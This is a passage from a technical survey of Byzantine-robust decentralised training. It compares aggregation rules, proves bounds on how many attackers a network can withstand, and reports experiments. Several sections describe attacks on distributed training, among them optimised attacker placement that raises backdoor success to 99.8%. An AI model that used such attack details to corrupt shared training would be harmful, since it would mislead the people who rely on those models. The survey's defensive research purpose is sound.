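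This gap nearly disappeared when the nodes used a robust rule, either clipping or the geometric median, and accuracy in the fully connected network stayed above 75%. The experiment therefore doesn't support the paper's statement that robust aggregation cannot close the gap. A stronger, more general argument for the server is that it can run any aggregation rule that a node can run, on at least as many inputs, and attackers cannot send it inconsistent messages. So decentralised training can at best match an honest server, but it can do better than a server that may itself be the attacker.

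A companion paper, *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022), reaches a similar conclusion about privacy. It finds that, with existing protections, only a fully connected network keeps data as private as a server does, and such a network loses the practical advantages of decentralisation. Raynal and colleagues likewise suspect that a network cannot be both robust and communication-efficient. However, their analysis of robustness assumes that each node keeps the same neighbours throughout training, so it doesn't settle the question for nodes that draw new peers every round.

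### A conflict between robustness and learning

Other limits apply with or without a server. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) studies rules that judge an update by its distance from a reference point. Suppose a node could set up a distance test that accepts every harmless update and rejects every harmful one. It could then generate candidate updates itself, keep those that pass, and train a good model alone, though very slowly, so it would have nothing to learn from the other nodes.

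They find the same conflict in rules that test how well a model performs with the new update. A node can run this test only on its own data. If those data are representative, the test is accurate, but the node could also train a good model without help. In an MNIST experiment with no attackers, a node with a tenth of the training data accepted about a third of the updates that happened to be harmful.

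For distance-based rules, the conflict appears in the choice of threshold. Raynal and Troncoso ran the state-override attack with 2 attackers and 18 honest nodes that used clipping. With a clipping threshold of 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 passes through the data, but the honest nodes learned nothing in a run without attackers. With a threshold of 5, the honest nodes learned quickly, but the attackers gained full control in just under 50 passes.

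The damage can be hard to notice. In a test with 10 participants, 2 of them attackers, the task was to predict diabetes from medical data. Under each of three robust rules, the final models predicted "no diabetes" for everyone, which was wrong for 32% of patients. This error rate equalled the best result in the study whose setup Raynal and Troncoso had copied.

In the published version, Raynal and Troncoso (2025) conclude that these rules are unsuitable for medicine and self-driving cars. Their theorem about distance concerns perfect filtering, which is much more than resilience requires. A resilient algorithm may let attackers influence the model as long as the gradient of the honest objective becomes small, so the theorem does not contradict the convergence guarantees. It does show that those guarantees give an individual patient little assurance. The experiments are less general because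 they covered only a few rules and left out nearest-neighbour mixing.

### Agreement on an average

Honest nodes could avoid drift by reaching consensus on one model in every round, but no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus when messages can take arbitrarily long. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020, published at NeurIPS 2021) that training needs only a weaker kind of agreement.

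El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this problem averaging agreement. The honest nodes start with vectors that are at most a distance $\Delta$ apart. After they exchange messages, their new vectors must be at most $\Delta/2^N$ apart, for any $N$ the designer chooses, and the average of the honest vectors must have moved by at most $C\Delta$. The constant $C$ measures how far attackers can pull the average. They prove that any solution gives a training algorithm with essentially the same $C$, and vice versa. The final gradient is then at most about $C$ times the largest difference between two honest nodes' gradients.

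Their training algorithm, LEARN, uses averaging agreement twice per round. The nodes first run it on their gradients and take a step with the result. They then run averaging agreement on their models to undo some of the drift.

Because of the equivalence, impossibility results also apply to training. With $b$ attackers and unlimited delays, a node can wait for only $n-b$ models. The $b$ missing models may be from slow but honest nodes, and $b$ of the models received may be false. That leaves $n-2b$ honest models, which outnumber the false ones only if $n>3b$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the problem when $n \le 3b$.

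They give two solutions, the first more accurate and the second able to tolerate more attackers. In minimum-diameter averaging, each node discards $b$ of the vectors it receives, chosen so that the rest lie as close together as possible, and averages the rest. This requires $n \ge 6b+1$, and the search takes exponential time. The second solution works whenever $n \ge 3b+1$. It combines the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol in which nodes relay what they have received so that an attacker cannot send different vectors to different nodes. With 100 nodes and 10 attackers, their formulas give $C \approx 0.69$ for minimum-diameter averaging and $C \approx 4.2$ for the trimmed mean. No algorithm can achieve a $C$ below 0.22 if each node waits for 90 vectors.

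Both solutions need many messages. In the same example, by round 1,000 of training, LEARN with minimum-diameter averaging repeats the all-to-all exchange 14 times for the gradients and twice for the models, which makes about 158,000 transfers in one round. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the slowdown relative to plain all-to-all averaging on 10 machines, with protection against one attacker but no actual attack. Minimum-diameter averaging was up to 1.7 times slower in a simplified version for nodes with identical data distributions, and the version for differing data took almost three times as long as the simplified one. The trimmed mean with reliable broadcast was more than ten times slower than plain averaging.

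### MoNNA

MoNNA, the algorithm that Farhadkhani and colleagues published in 2023, usually needs only one exchange per round. Each honest node computes a stochastic gradient, updates its local momentum and takes a step. It then sends its model to all other nodes and waits for $n-b-1$ models. Counting its own, it now has $n-b$. It discards the $b$ models furthest from its own and averages the rest:

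$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{j\in N_i} x_j,$$

where $N_i$ contains node $i$ and the $n-2b-1$ nodes whose models are nearest to its own. With 26 nodes and 5 attackers, a node waits for 20 models, discards 5 and averages 16, including its own.

Each honest node in MoNNA filters the models it receives by their distance from its own model, which is certain to be honest. This takes little computation because the node doesn't need the distances between the other models. MoNNA uses signed echo broadcast to prevent an attacker from sending different versions of a message to different nodes. A sender must collect signatures for its message from enough nodes that any two groups of signers share an honest node. Since honest nodes sign only one version, an attacker cannot collect enough signatures for two.

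The honest nodes can still drift apart, because they may receive different subsets of the models. To analyse this, Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced a criterion called $(\alpha,\lambda)$-reduction. Let $x_i$ be the honest nodes' models before the exchange, $y_i$ their models after it, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the averages. The exchange satisfies the criterion if, whatever the attackers do,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|y_i-\bar y\|^2 \le \alpha\, V, \qquad \|\bar y-\bar x\|^2 \le \lambda\, V, \qquad V=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i-\bar x\|^2.$$

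The parameter $\alpha$ limits the share of the disagreement that remains after an exchange, and $\lambda$ limits how far attackers can shift the honest average, relative to the disagreement before the exchange.

In the five-node example, the median left the honest values at 0, 0, 1 and 1, so its $\alpha$ is at least 1. Now suppose all messages arrive, and each node drops the value furthest from its own and averages the other four. Against the same attack, the nodes at 0 move to 0.25 and those at 1 move to 0.75. Their average stays at 0.5, and the disagreement falls to a quarter of its original value. If the attacker instead sends 1 to everyone, the nodes move to 0.5 and 0.75. The disagreement then falls to a sixteenth of its original value, but the average shifts to 0.625. The squared shift is also a sixteenth of the original disagreement.

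### Why it is enough for disagreement to shrink

An exchange does not have to make the nodes agree. It only has to satisfy $\alpha<1$. To see why, let $r$ be the typical distance (root mean square) of the honest models from their average, and suppose that one local step with learning rate $\eta$ increases it by at most $\eta s$. After the next exchange, the distance is at most $\sqrt\alpha\,(r+\eta s)$. If all nodes start from the same model, it can therefore never exceed

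$$\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{1-\sqrt\alpha}\,\eta s.$$

For $\alpha=0.25$, this limit equals $\eta s$, the drift from a single step. For $\alpha=0.988$, it is 165 times as large, but it is still finite, and a smaller learning rate lowers it. With $\alpha=1$ there is no limit, because each round can add another $\eta s$. (The calculation leaves out one complication: drift itself makes the gradients differ more. A small enough learning rate keeps this effect under control.)

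The shift of the average is more stubborn. In each round, attackers can move it by up to $\sqrt\lambda\,\eta s/(1-\sqrt\alpha)$. This shrinks with the learning rate, but so does the useful gradient step, so the ratio between them stays the same. The effect is that of a persistent error in the gradient, whose square is of order $\lambda s^2/(1-\alpha)^2$. Since $s^2$ is of the order of the gradient noise plus the heterogeneity, this agrees with what Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for training without momentum, where the final squared gradient is of order

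$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{nT}}+\frac{\lambda\,(\sigma^2+G^2)}{(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

More rounds reduce only the first term. With momentum, the contribution of $\sigma^2$ to the second term also vanishes over time.

With one exchange per round, MoNNA provably achieves $\alpha = 9.88\,b/(n-b)$ and $\lambda = 9\,b/(n-b)$, so $\alpha$ is below 1 when $n \ge 11b$. The remaining error is then of order $(b/n)G^2$, and no algorithm can improve on this order, even with a server. If the nodes repeat the exchange a number of times that grows with $\log n$, MoNNA tolerates any share of attackers below one fifth, though it may need more rounds of training.

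The order of the error leaves out large constants. With 1 attacker among 100 nodes, the theorem bounds the remaining error by about $134\,G^2$. With 9 attackers among 99 nodes, the largest share it covers, the bound is about 33 million $G^2$, because $1-\alpha$ is only 0.012. Close to this limit, the theorem guarantees bounded drift but almost nothing about the quality of the model.

MoNNA withstood far more attackers in experiments than its theorem allows. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested it with 5 attackers among 26 nodes on MNIST and 3 among 16 on CIFAR-10. They used only one exchange per round, for which the theorem would allow 2 attackers and 1 attacker respectively. They simulated worst-case delays by always letting the attackers' messages arrive first. The attacks were sign flipping, *Fall of Empires*, *A Little Is Enough* and label flipping, in which attackers train on falsely labelled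 data. MoNNA was almost as accurate under all four as ordinary training without attackers. On CIFAR-10, clipping came close to MoNNA's accuracy only under label flipping, and its accuracy fell to 10% under two of the other attacks. LEARN failed in these tests despite computing 20 times as many gradients as MoNNA. The networks were small, and the nodes' data differed only moderately on CIFAR-10.

The main obstacle to larger networks is the traffic of all-to-all exchange, which grows with the square of the number of nodes, $n$. El Mrini and colleagues use RPEL to reduce the number of transfers from order $n^2$ to order $n\log n$. Their analysis reuses $(\alpha,\lambda)$-reduction.

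### Random checks when the data are public

Nodes can also cut traffic by computing one shared aggregate. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes such a protocol for volunteers who pool their computers to train on public data. The protocol splits the gradient into $n$ slices and makes each node responsible for one. Every node sends each slice of its gradient to the responsible node, which combines the copies with a robust rule and returns the result to everyone. With 100 nodes and a 2-gigabyte gradient, each node sends about 4 gigabytes, compared with 198 in all-to-all exchange. The number of messages still grows with $n^2$, but most are small.

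Robust aggregation limits the damage in a single step, and random checks deal with attackers who persist. A public random seed fixes which data each node must use, so anyone can recompute its gradient. Before sending slices of its gradient, each node publishes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that commits it to those values. After the step, the nodes jointly generate a random number that no attacker can predict or influence, and use it to choose a few validators. Each validator recomputes one other node's gradient. If a validator reports a mismatch, all nodes recompute that gradient and ban either the cheating node or the false accuser.

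In a test with 64 machines, 31 of them attackers, and four validators per step, the honest machines banned every attacker within 100 to 150 steps. That is roughly as expected, since at the start an honest validator checks any given attacker about once in 31 steps. The theory covers a much smaller share of attackers, less than a tenth according to Farhadkhani and colleagues.

The checks depend on everyone having access to the data, so they don't work for hospitals with private records.

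### Random committees for private data

Giskard, a protocol by Touat and colleagues, computes a shared aggregate without revealing anyone's update. Small random committees do the calculation using secret sharing, in which a node splits a number into pieces and gives one to each committee member. A few pieces reveal nothing about the number, but the members can add up many nodes' numbers using only the pieces.

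Sorting numbers in this form takes a lot of computing resources, so Giskard finds the median of each parameter by counting. Suppose four honest nodes have the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and there is one attacker. The protocol counts how many of the five values are at most 1.0. If at least three are, it next tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Each count halves the remaining range, so ten counts narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. For each count, a node submits 1 if its value is at most the threshold and 0 otherwise, and the committee checks that every submission is 0 or 1. The attacker can therefore move the result only between 1.0, by always submitting 1, and 1.1, by always submitting 0.

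The committees form a tree. The bottom committees collect answers from the nodes, and each committee passes its total upwards, still in secret form. The root committee adds random noise to protect individual nodes' data, publishes the count and sends out the next threshold. The protocol tolerates fewer than $n/4$ attackers, provided they also make up less than a quarter of every committee.

Giskard randomly draws committees to do the calculation but uses all nodes' values, unlike methods in which each node uses values from only a few random peers. The attackers' share of the inputs is therefore always $b/n$, and the aggregation rule doesn't have to allow for unlucky samples. All honest nodes receive the same result, so their models cannot drift apart, and attackers gain nothing by sending different values to different nodes. The nodes draw the committees only once, before training, whereas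 peer sampling risks a bad draw at every node in every round.

However, the committees must be large. Touat and colleagues allow a failure probability of $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. At that level, the Kullback–Leibler bound used for FedRo gives a single committee about 300 members if a tenth of all nodes are attackers, and about 3,800 if a fifth are. Committee size depends on how far the attackers' share is below a quarter, and hardly at all on the size of the network.

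Touat and colleagues modelled Giskard's traffic for up to a million nodes, based on an implementation of the protocol's parts. With a tenth of the nodes attacking, the busiest node's traffic grows from 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 nodes to 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. If a single committee did all the work, its members' traffic would grow about 572-fold over the same range. These figures are for the median of a single parameter, and traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In an ordinary all-to-all exchange among a million nodes, each node would send and receive about 4 megabytes per parameter, so Giskard's traffic is low only compared with that of other protocols that keep the updates secret.

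Separate tests measured accuracy without the cryptography. On MNIST, with 25 of 100 nodes running the *Fall of Empires* attack, Giskard's median reached 96% accuracy when the nodes' data differed moderately. It fell to 18% in the most extreme case, where about half the nodes had at least three quarters of their images from a single class. In that case, the trimmed mean reached 47%, and a filter whose calculations are too complex for secret sharing reached 97%. The attackers in these tests could see all the honest updates, which Giskard would hide from them.

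When privacy requires noise, Giskard has an advantage because it adds the noise to the combined counts. If every node instead adds noise to its own update, the honest updates spread out and attackers can hide among them more easily. In a simulation with 11,850 nodes, 24% of them attackers, Giskard's method was more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level than two methods that add noise at each node.

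Giskard's security proof assumes that attackers choose which nodes to corrupt before the protocol starts, and the tree stays the same throughout training. An attacker who could corrupt nodes later would need only about a quarter of the root committee to exceed what the protocol tolerates. If the committee has 300 members, that is about 75 nodes out of a million. When every node draws its own new peers each round, there is no such small group to target.

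## Robust training on a fixed sparse graph, 2019 to 2026

All-to-all exchange and random committees both require that any node can message any other. On a fixed sparse graph, a node receives models only from its few neighbours. This keeps traffic low, but the aggregation rule has few inputs, and how well it protects a node depends on who that node's neighbours are.

### Gossip averaging and connectivity

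The weighted average that a node takes in gossip averaging amounts to a step towards its neighbours:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - c\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j).$$

The sum runs over node $i$'s neighbours, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$, and $c$ is a step size. Because each link has the same weight in both directions, the average over all nodes stays constant while the individual models move towards it. A popular choice is the Metropolis weight, $w_{ij}=1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of node $i$'s neighbours. Nodes can compute it without knowing the rest of the graph, and an attacker that lies about its number of neighbours can't raise its weight at node $i$ above $1/(1+d_i)$.

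The speed of gossip depends on the graph's algebraic connectivity, $\mu_2$. To define it, give each node a number $v_i$ so that the numbers add up to zero but are not all zero. Then

$$\mu_2=\min_{v}\;\frac{\sum_{(i,j)}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

where the upper sum runs over all links. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, every node in a piece can have the same number, no link joins different numbers, and $\mu_2$ is zero. With a small enough step size, each exchange multiplies the squared distance of the models from their average by at most $1-c\mu_2$.

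When 100 nodes are all linked to each other with weight 1, $\mu_2$ is 100 and a single exchange can bring every node to the average. In a ring of 100 nodes, $\mu_2$ is about 0.004, and a difference between opposite sides of the ring takes about 700 exchanges to halve. Connectivity can be poor even when every node has many neighbours. If two fully connected groups of ten nodes are joined by a single link, every node has at least nine neighbours, but $\mu_2$ is below 0.2.

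Attackers can destroy the connectivity that honest nodes rely on. In these two small graphs, X and Y are attackers:

```
A --- B --- X --- C --- D          X --- E --- Y
```

On the left, A and B can learn from C and D only through X. If X sends B's own model back to B and C's own model back to C, the two sides never influence each other. On the right, E receives only false models, so it must either let the attackers steer it or ignore them and train alone. No aggregation rule can fix either problem, so guarantees for graphs depend on the honest subgraph, the graph that remains after deleting the attackers and their links. From here on, $\mu_2$ refers to the honest subgraph, and it is zero for the example on the left.

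### Trimming the neighbours' values

ByRDiE, which Yang and Bajwa published in 2019, and BRIDGE, by Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2022), apply the trimmed mean at every node. A node trims its neighbours' values, averages the rest with its own value, and takes a gradient step:

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{d_i-2\hat b+1}\sum_{j\in R_i\cup\{i\}}x_j-\eta\, g_i,$$

where $R_i$ contains the neighbours whose values survive. ByRDiE updates one parameter at a time, and BRIDGE updates them all together. A node only has to know $\hat b$, an upper limit on the attackers among its neighbours, but it needs more than $2\hat b$ neighbours. Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, point out that ByRDiE also assumes an honest majority among the messages that each honest node receives.

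Trimming can also block honest information. For example, two groups of five honest nodes start at 0 and 1 respectively, and each node is linked to the other four in its group and to one partner in the other group. With $\hat b=1$, a node at 0 receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, drops the 1 and one of the zeros, and stays at 0. Nodes at 1 stay there for the same reason, so the groups never move even though there is no attacker. Plain gossip would bring all ten nodes to 0.5.

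Another weakness is that well-connected nodes can count for too much. If a hub has four neighbours with no other links, and every node repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours' values, the hub's starting value gets 38% of the final weight instead of 20%. Metropolis weights prevent this in ordinary gossip because they are symmetric, but a trimmed average lacks that symmetry. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, observe that averaging the neighbours' models, even robustly, gives a biased estimate of the overall average on a sparse graph. The bias does little harm if all nodes have similar data, as the analysis of BRIDGE assumes.

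### ClippedGossip and the threshold nobody can compute

ClippedGossip, which He and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the gossip step but limits how far each neighbour can pull:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathrm{clip}(x_j-x_i,\tau_i),\qquad \mathrm{clip}(z,\tau)=z\cdot\min(1,\tau/\|z\|).$$

The difficulty is choosing the threshold $\tau_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the total weight of the attackers among node $i$'s neighbours. They can move the node by at most $\delta_i\tau_i$, which favours a low threshold. But a low threshold also shortens honest differences, and the resulting error can be as large as $S_i/\tau_i$, where

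$$S_i=\sum_{j\in H}w_{ij}\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

The two limits are equal at $\tau_i=\sqrt{S_i/\delta_i}$, which is essentially the threshold that He and colleagues analyse. The squared error is then at most $4\delta_iS_i$.

Suppose a node at 0 has four honest neighbours at 1 and one attacker, and every link has weight 1/6. The honest neighbours alone would move the node to 0.67. Here $S_i$ is 4/6 and $\delta_i$ is 1/6, so the threshold is 2. If the attacker sends 1,000, clipping reduces it to 2 and the node moves to 1.0.

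$S_i$ is a sum over the honest neighbours only. To compute it, a node would have to know which neighbours are attackers, and it could then ignore them. If the node in the example includes all five neighbours in the sum, the attacker's 1,000 raises the threshold to about 1,000, and the node's value jumps to 167.

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls this a major problem because results are very sensitive to the threshold, and it is unclear what happens when the threshold is too high and nodes clip too little. Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no constant threshold can meet their robustness condition. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a workable substitute, though no theory supports it. It sums over only the nearest neighbours, as many as there are honest neighbours.

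### Remove-then-Clip

Yang and Ghaderi replace the unknown honest set with one that a node can construct. Let $\delta_{\max}$ be the largest value of $\delta_i$ at any honest node. Each node removes its most distant neighbours one by one, as long as their total weight doesn't exceed $\delta_{\max}$. It then clips the others' differences with the threshold

$$\tau_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_{\max}}\sum_{j\in S}w_{ij}\|x_i-x_j\|^2},$$

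where $S$ now contains the neighbours that remain. In the example, the node removes the attacker's 1,000 and moves to 0.67, exactly as if the attacker didn't exist. A subtler attacker sends −0.9. An honest neighbour is then further away, so the node removes that neighbour instead and moves only to 0.35.

The algorithm requires an estimate of $\delta_{\max}$. If none is available, Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a low value and raising it until training works, which requires repeating part of the training and recognising a bad result.

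Their theorem leaves a squared gradient of order $\delta_{\max}\zeta^2/\gamma^2$, where $\zeta$ is the largest difference between an honest node's gradient and the honest average. The spectral gap $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the honest subgraph becomes less connected. For a ring of 100 honest nodes with Metropolis weights, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 580,000. The theorem also requires $\delta_{\max}$ to be at most of order $\gamma^2$, so it gives practically no guarantee for such a graph.

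The experiments used a much denser graph, with 30 nodes and a 50% chance of a link between any two. Yang and Ghaderi sorted MNIST by digit before dividing it, so each node saw only a few digits. With 5 attackers, Remove-then-Clip was 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than ClippedGossip when training a small neural network, depending on the attack. With 10 attackers, it led by 4 points under *A Little Is Enough*, 26 under *Fall of Empires* and 35 under Dissensus.

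### CS+ and GTS

Gaucher and colleagues showed that several of these methods fit one formula,

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i-c\,F\big((w_{ij},\,x_i-x_j)_j\big),$$

where $F$ is a robust substitute for the weighted sum. Each node applies the rule to its differences from its neighbours and not to their models, which preserves the structure of gossip. They study two practical choices for $F$:

- GTS (geometric trimmed sum) drops the longest differences, up to a total weight of $\delta_{\max}$, and adds up the rest.
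- CS+ (a clipped sum) drops nothing. It clips all differences to the length at which the longest ones reach a total weight of $2\delta_{\max}$. If every link has weight 1 and a node may have three attackers as neighbours, the threshold is the length of the sixth-longest difference.

Both need only $\delta_{\max}$. In the earlier example, the honest neighbours alone would move the node to 0.67. The table shows where an attacker can move it.

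| Rule | What the node must know | Values the attacker can force |
|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, analysed threshold | which neighbours are honest | 0.33 to 1.00 |
| Remove-then-Clip | $\delta_{\max}$ | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| GTS | $\delta_{\max}$ | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| CS+ | $\delta_{\max}$ | 0.50 to 0.83 |

CS+ never fully removes an obvious attacker's influence, but it doesn't discard an honest neighbour when the attacker is subtle, so its largest error is half that of the other rules.

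To compare rules in general, Gaucher and colleagues use a factor $\rho$, the smallest number for which

$$\Big\|F-\sum_{j\in H}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)\Big\|^2\le\rho\,\delta_{\max}\sum_{j\in H}w_{ij}\|x_i-x_j\|^2$$

always holds. They prove that $\rho$ is at most 2 for CS+ and at most 4 for GTS and for ClippedGossip's analysed threshold. If $V$ is again the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average, one exchange reduces the mean squared distance from that same average to at most

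$$\big(1-c\,(\mu_2-2\rho\,\delta_{\max})\big)\,V.$$

The honest links pull the models together at a rate of $\mu_2$, and attackers can cancel at most $2\rho\,\delta_{\max}$ of it. Progress is certain with CS+ if $4\delta_{\max}<\mu_2$ and with GTS if $8\delta_{\max}<\mu_2$. When every node has a link to every other, CS+ therefore tolerates attackers up to a fifth of the network and GTS up to a ninth. On such a network, GTS is the same rule that MoNNA uses, and MoNNA's own theorem stops at one eleventh. (The comparison assumes that all messages arrive on time. If nodes don't wait for late messages, the bound on $\rho$ doubles.)

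Older guarantees for sparse graphs are much weaker. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the guarantee for ClippedGossip has an additional factor that shrinks quickly in large sparse networks. IOS, a 2023 rule by Wu, Chen and Ling, repeatedly discards outlying neighbours. Its guarantee weakens as the number of honest nodes grows, and with 100 honest nodes in a fully connected network it covers an attacker share of about 1%.

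Repeating the exchange brings the honest nodes' models as close together as the designer wants, but each repetition also lets attackers shift the average a little. On a poorly connected graph, the honest nodes can end up agreeing closely on a model that is further from the original average than their separate models were.

### How many attackers a graph can withstand

CS+ is within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee of this kind. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can promise to bring the honest nodes closer to their average, on the basis of $\mu_2$ and $\delta_{\max}$ alone, unless

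$$2\,\delta_{\max}<\mu_2.$$

The proof divides the nodes into three groups of equal size. Each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to $k$ nodes in each of the other two groups. All the nodes in one group are attackers, but the honest nodes don't know which group.

Suppose groups 1 and 2 report the value 0 and group 3 reports 1. If group 3 is Byzantine, all honest nodes already agree on 0, so a node in group 1 must stay at 0. If group 2 is Byzantine instead, the node receives the same messages, so it still stays at 0.

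Now suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold 0 and 1 respectively. The attackers in group 3 report 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. Each honest group sees one other group report its own value, so neither changes its value or learns from the other. With weights of 1, $\delta_{\max}$ is $k$ and $\mu_2$ is $2k$, which is exactly at the limit. The attack works even though each node can have far more honest neighbours than false ones, because most of the honest ones belong to its own group.

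The earlier example of two groups of five, with one partner each, has $\mu_2 = 2$. If each node must allow for one attacker, that graph is also at the limit, which explains why the trimmed mean got stuck there. For a fully connected network, the condition requires attackers to make up less than a third of the nodes, a limit already known from other work. Some algorithms might still work on some graphs with $2\delta_{\max}\ge\mu_2$, and a guarantee that uses other properties of the graph might cover some of them.

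Gaucher and colleagues based a new attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, on the same weak point between groups. Dissensus is designed to increase disagreement in the next exchange, while Spectral Heterogeneity is designed to increase it over a longer horizon. It finds the two parts of the honest subgraph with the weakest connection between them and pushes their models in opposite directions. They tested it on MNIST with 26 honest nodes in two groups of 13, with each node linked to eight nodes in the other group. The attack did more damage than Dissensus or *A Little Is Enough* to ClippedGossip, GTS and IOS, while CS+ held up well. On this graph, the theory covers up to three attackers per neighbourhood for CS+ and one for GTS, and the impossibility result applies from eight.

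### Why placement matters

A designer cannot compute $\delta_{\max}$ or $\mu_2$, because both depend on which nodes are attackers. If the designer knows only that there are at most $b$ attackers, they have to assume the worst placement, in which all $b$ are neighbours of the same honest node.

With 10 attackers among 100 nodes and weights of 1, $\delta_{\max}$ is then 10 and CS+ needs a $\mu_2$ above 40, which requires every honest node to have at least 40 honest neighbours. A node that also has all 10 attackers as neighbours exchanges models with half the network. Even a rule that reached the theoretical limit would need 20 honest neighbours per node. If the attackers' positions were random, a node with 20 neighbours would have two attackers among them on average, but the guarantee depends on the node with the most attackers as neighbours.

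Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which nodes to corrupt. Earlier experiments had mostly placed attackers at random or by hand. Their score for a set $B$ of attackers is

$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik},$$

where $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight that reaches node $i$ from node $k$ over $t$ rounds of plain averaging. The search adds the node that raises the score most until it has enough attackers, and then swaps single nodes until no swap helps. It needs the full graph but no training runs.

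They tested this with plain averaging on six kinds of graph, using 50 nodes, 5 of them attackers, and an average of four to five neighbours per node. After 30 rounds on MNIST, randomly placed attackers had reduced the honest nodes' accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the graph, while attackers in optimised positions had reduced it by about 21 points on every graph. Placing attackers at the nodes with the most neighbours worked well on graphs with hubs. But on a graph whose nodes had links only to others nearby, as in a sensor network, it was no better than random placement, and both reduced accuracy by 15 points.

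The attackers' placement mattered more for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer. On a graph with a dense core and a sparse periphery, the trigger worked on 17% of test images when the attackers were placed at random and on 61% when their positions were optimised.

Robust aggregation didn't remove the effect of attacker placement. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an evaluation of BALANCE, a rule that accepts only models close to the node's own, with 4 of the 20 nodes controlled by an attacker. Moving these 4 from their original positions to the optimised ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 39% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16% to 82% on a ring. They didn't test CS+ or GTS this way. The nodes had similar data, and the attacker could corrupt any node, whereas a real attacker may be limited to vulnerable machines.

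The score measures average exposure, so it favours attackers that together reach as much of the network as possible. An attacker who wants to ruin one particular hospital's model would surround that hospital instead. Both attacks are possible on a fixed graph because its links don't change, so the attacker can plan around them.

### Identifying attackers and cutting their links

All the rules so far leave attackers in the network and limit their influence. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, try to identify them and then train normally. The nodes first train for a while with an existing robust rule so that their models are similar. Each node then computes two gradients on separate halves of a reserved batch of data and sends both to its neighbours. Node $i$ scores neighbour $j$ by

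$$S_{ij}=(g_j^{(1)}-\hat g_i)^\top\,\Omega_i\,(g_j^{(2)}-\hat g_i),$$

where $\hat g_i$ is a robust average of the neighbours' first gradients and $\Omega_i$ is a scaling matrix. An honest neighbour's two gradients differ from the average only by independent noise, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data are false, both gradients deviate in the same direction and the score is large and positive.

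The node uses the negative scores to estimate how many of its high-scoring neighbours are honest. If ten neighbours score above 50 and two score below −50, about two of the ten are probably honest neighbours with unlucky noise. The node picks the lowest threshold at which this estimated share of false alarms is no more than a chosen level, such as 20%, and stops listening to the neighbours above it. The nodes then need no robust rule and run ordinary decentralised SGD, with a correction for links that now carry models in only one direction.

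If the nodes find all the attackers and the graph of the remaining honest nodes stays connected, the gradient goes to zero at the same rate as without attackers. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is likely on a random graph with enough links. Their proof also assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, and that the attackers' data differ from it by clearly more than the noise.

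The result is consistent with the unavoidable error of order $(b/n)G^2$, because honest nodes with the same data distribution differ only through their finite samples. In that case the remaining error in Yang and Ghaderi's theorem is also small. If the distributions differ, the test could flag an honest hospital with unusual data as an attacker. The test also runs only once, so a node could behave honestly until it ends and then attack.

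In tests on MNIST with 150 nodes, 30 of them attackers, the procedure found every attacker under all three attacks. Between 4% and 40% of the neighbours that nodes cut off were honest. Under *Fall of Empires*, the average of the honest models reached 10.9% accuracy with IOS alone and 97.4% when the nodes used IOS for only the first 30 of 500 rounds and then cut off the suspects. BALANCE alone already reached 97.2%, which left little to gain. The conditions were favourable because a node had about 75 neighbours to compare and the attacks were much more conspicuous than *A Little Is Enough*.

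### When plain averaging is safer

A robust rule can do more harm than good when the attacker is weaker. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies nodes that have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. These nodes compute real gradients on bad data and pass on their neighbours' models correctly. For example, a group of users might mark harmful posts as safe while their devices train a shared moderation model.

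Peng and colleagues assume that a poisoned gradient differs from the honest average by at most a fixed amount $A$. Plain gossip then leaves a squared gradient of order $\delta^2A^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of poisoned nodes in the whole network. The graph doesn't matter, because symmetric weights give every node the same long-run influence. The error of robust rules depends instead on the largest share of poisoned nodes in any honest node's neighbourhood, counting the node itself. When honest nodes' data differ so much that their gradients are about as far from the average as the poisoned ones, plain gossip has the smaller error whenever this local share exceeds $\delta$. The matching lower bound for robust rules covers the trimmed mean and IOS but not clipping.

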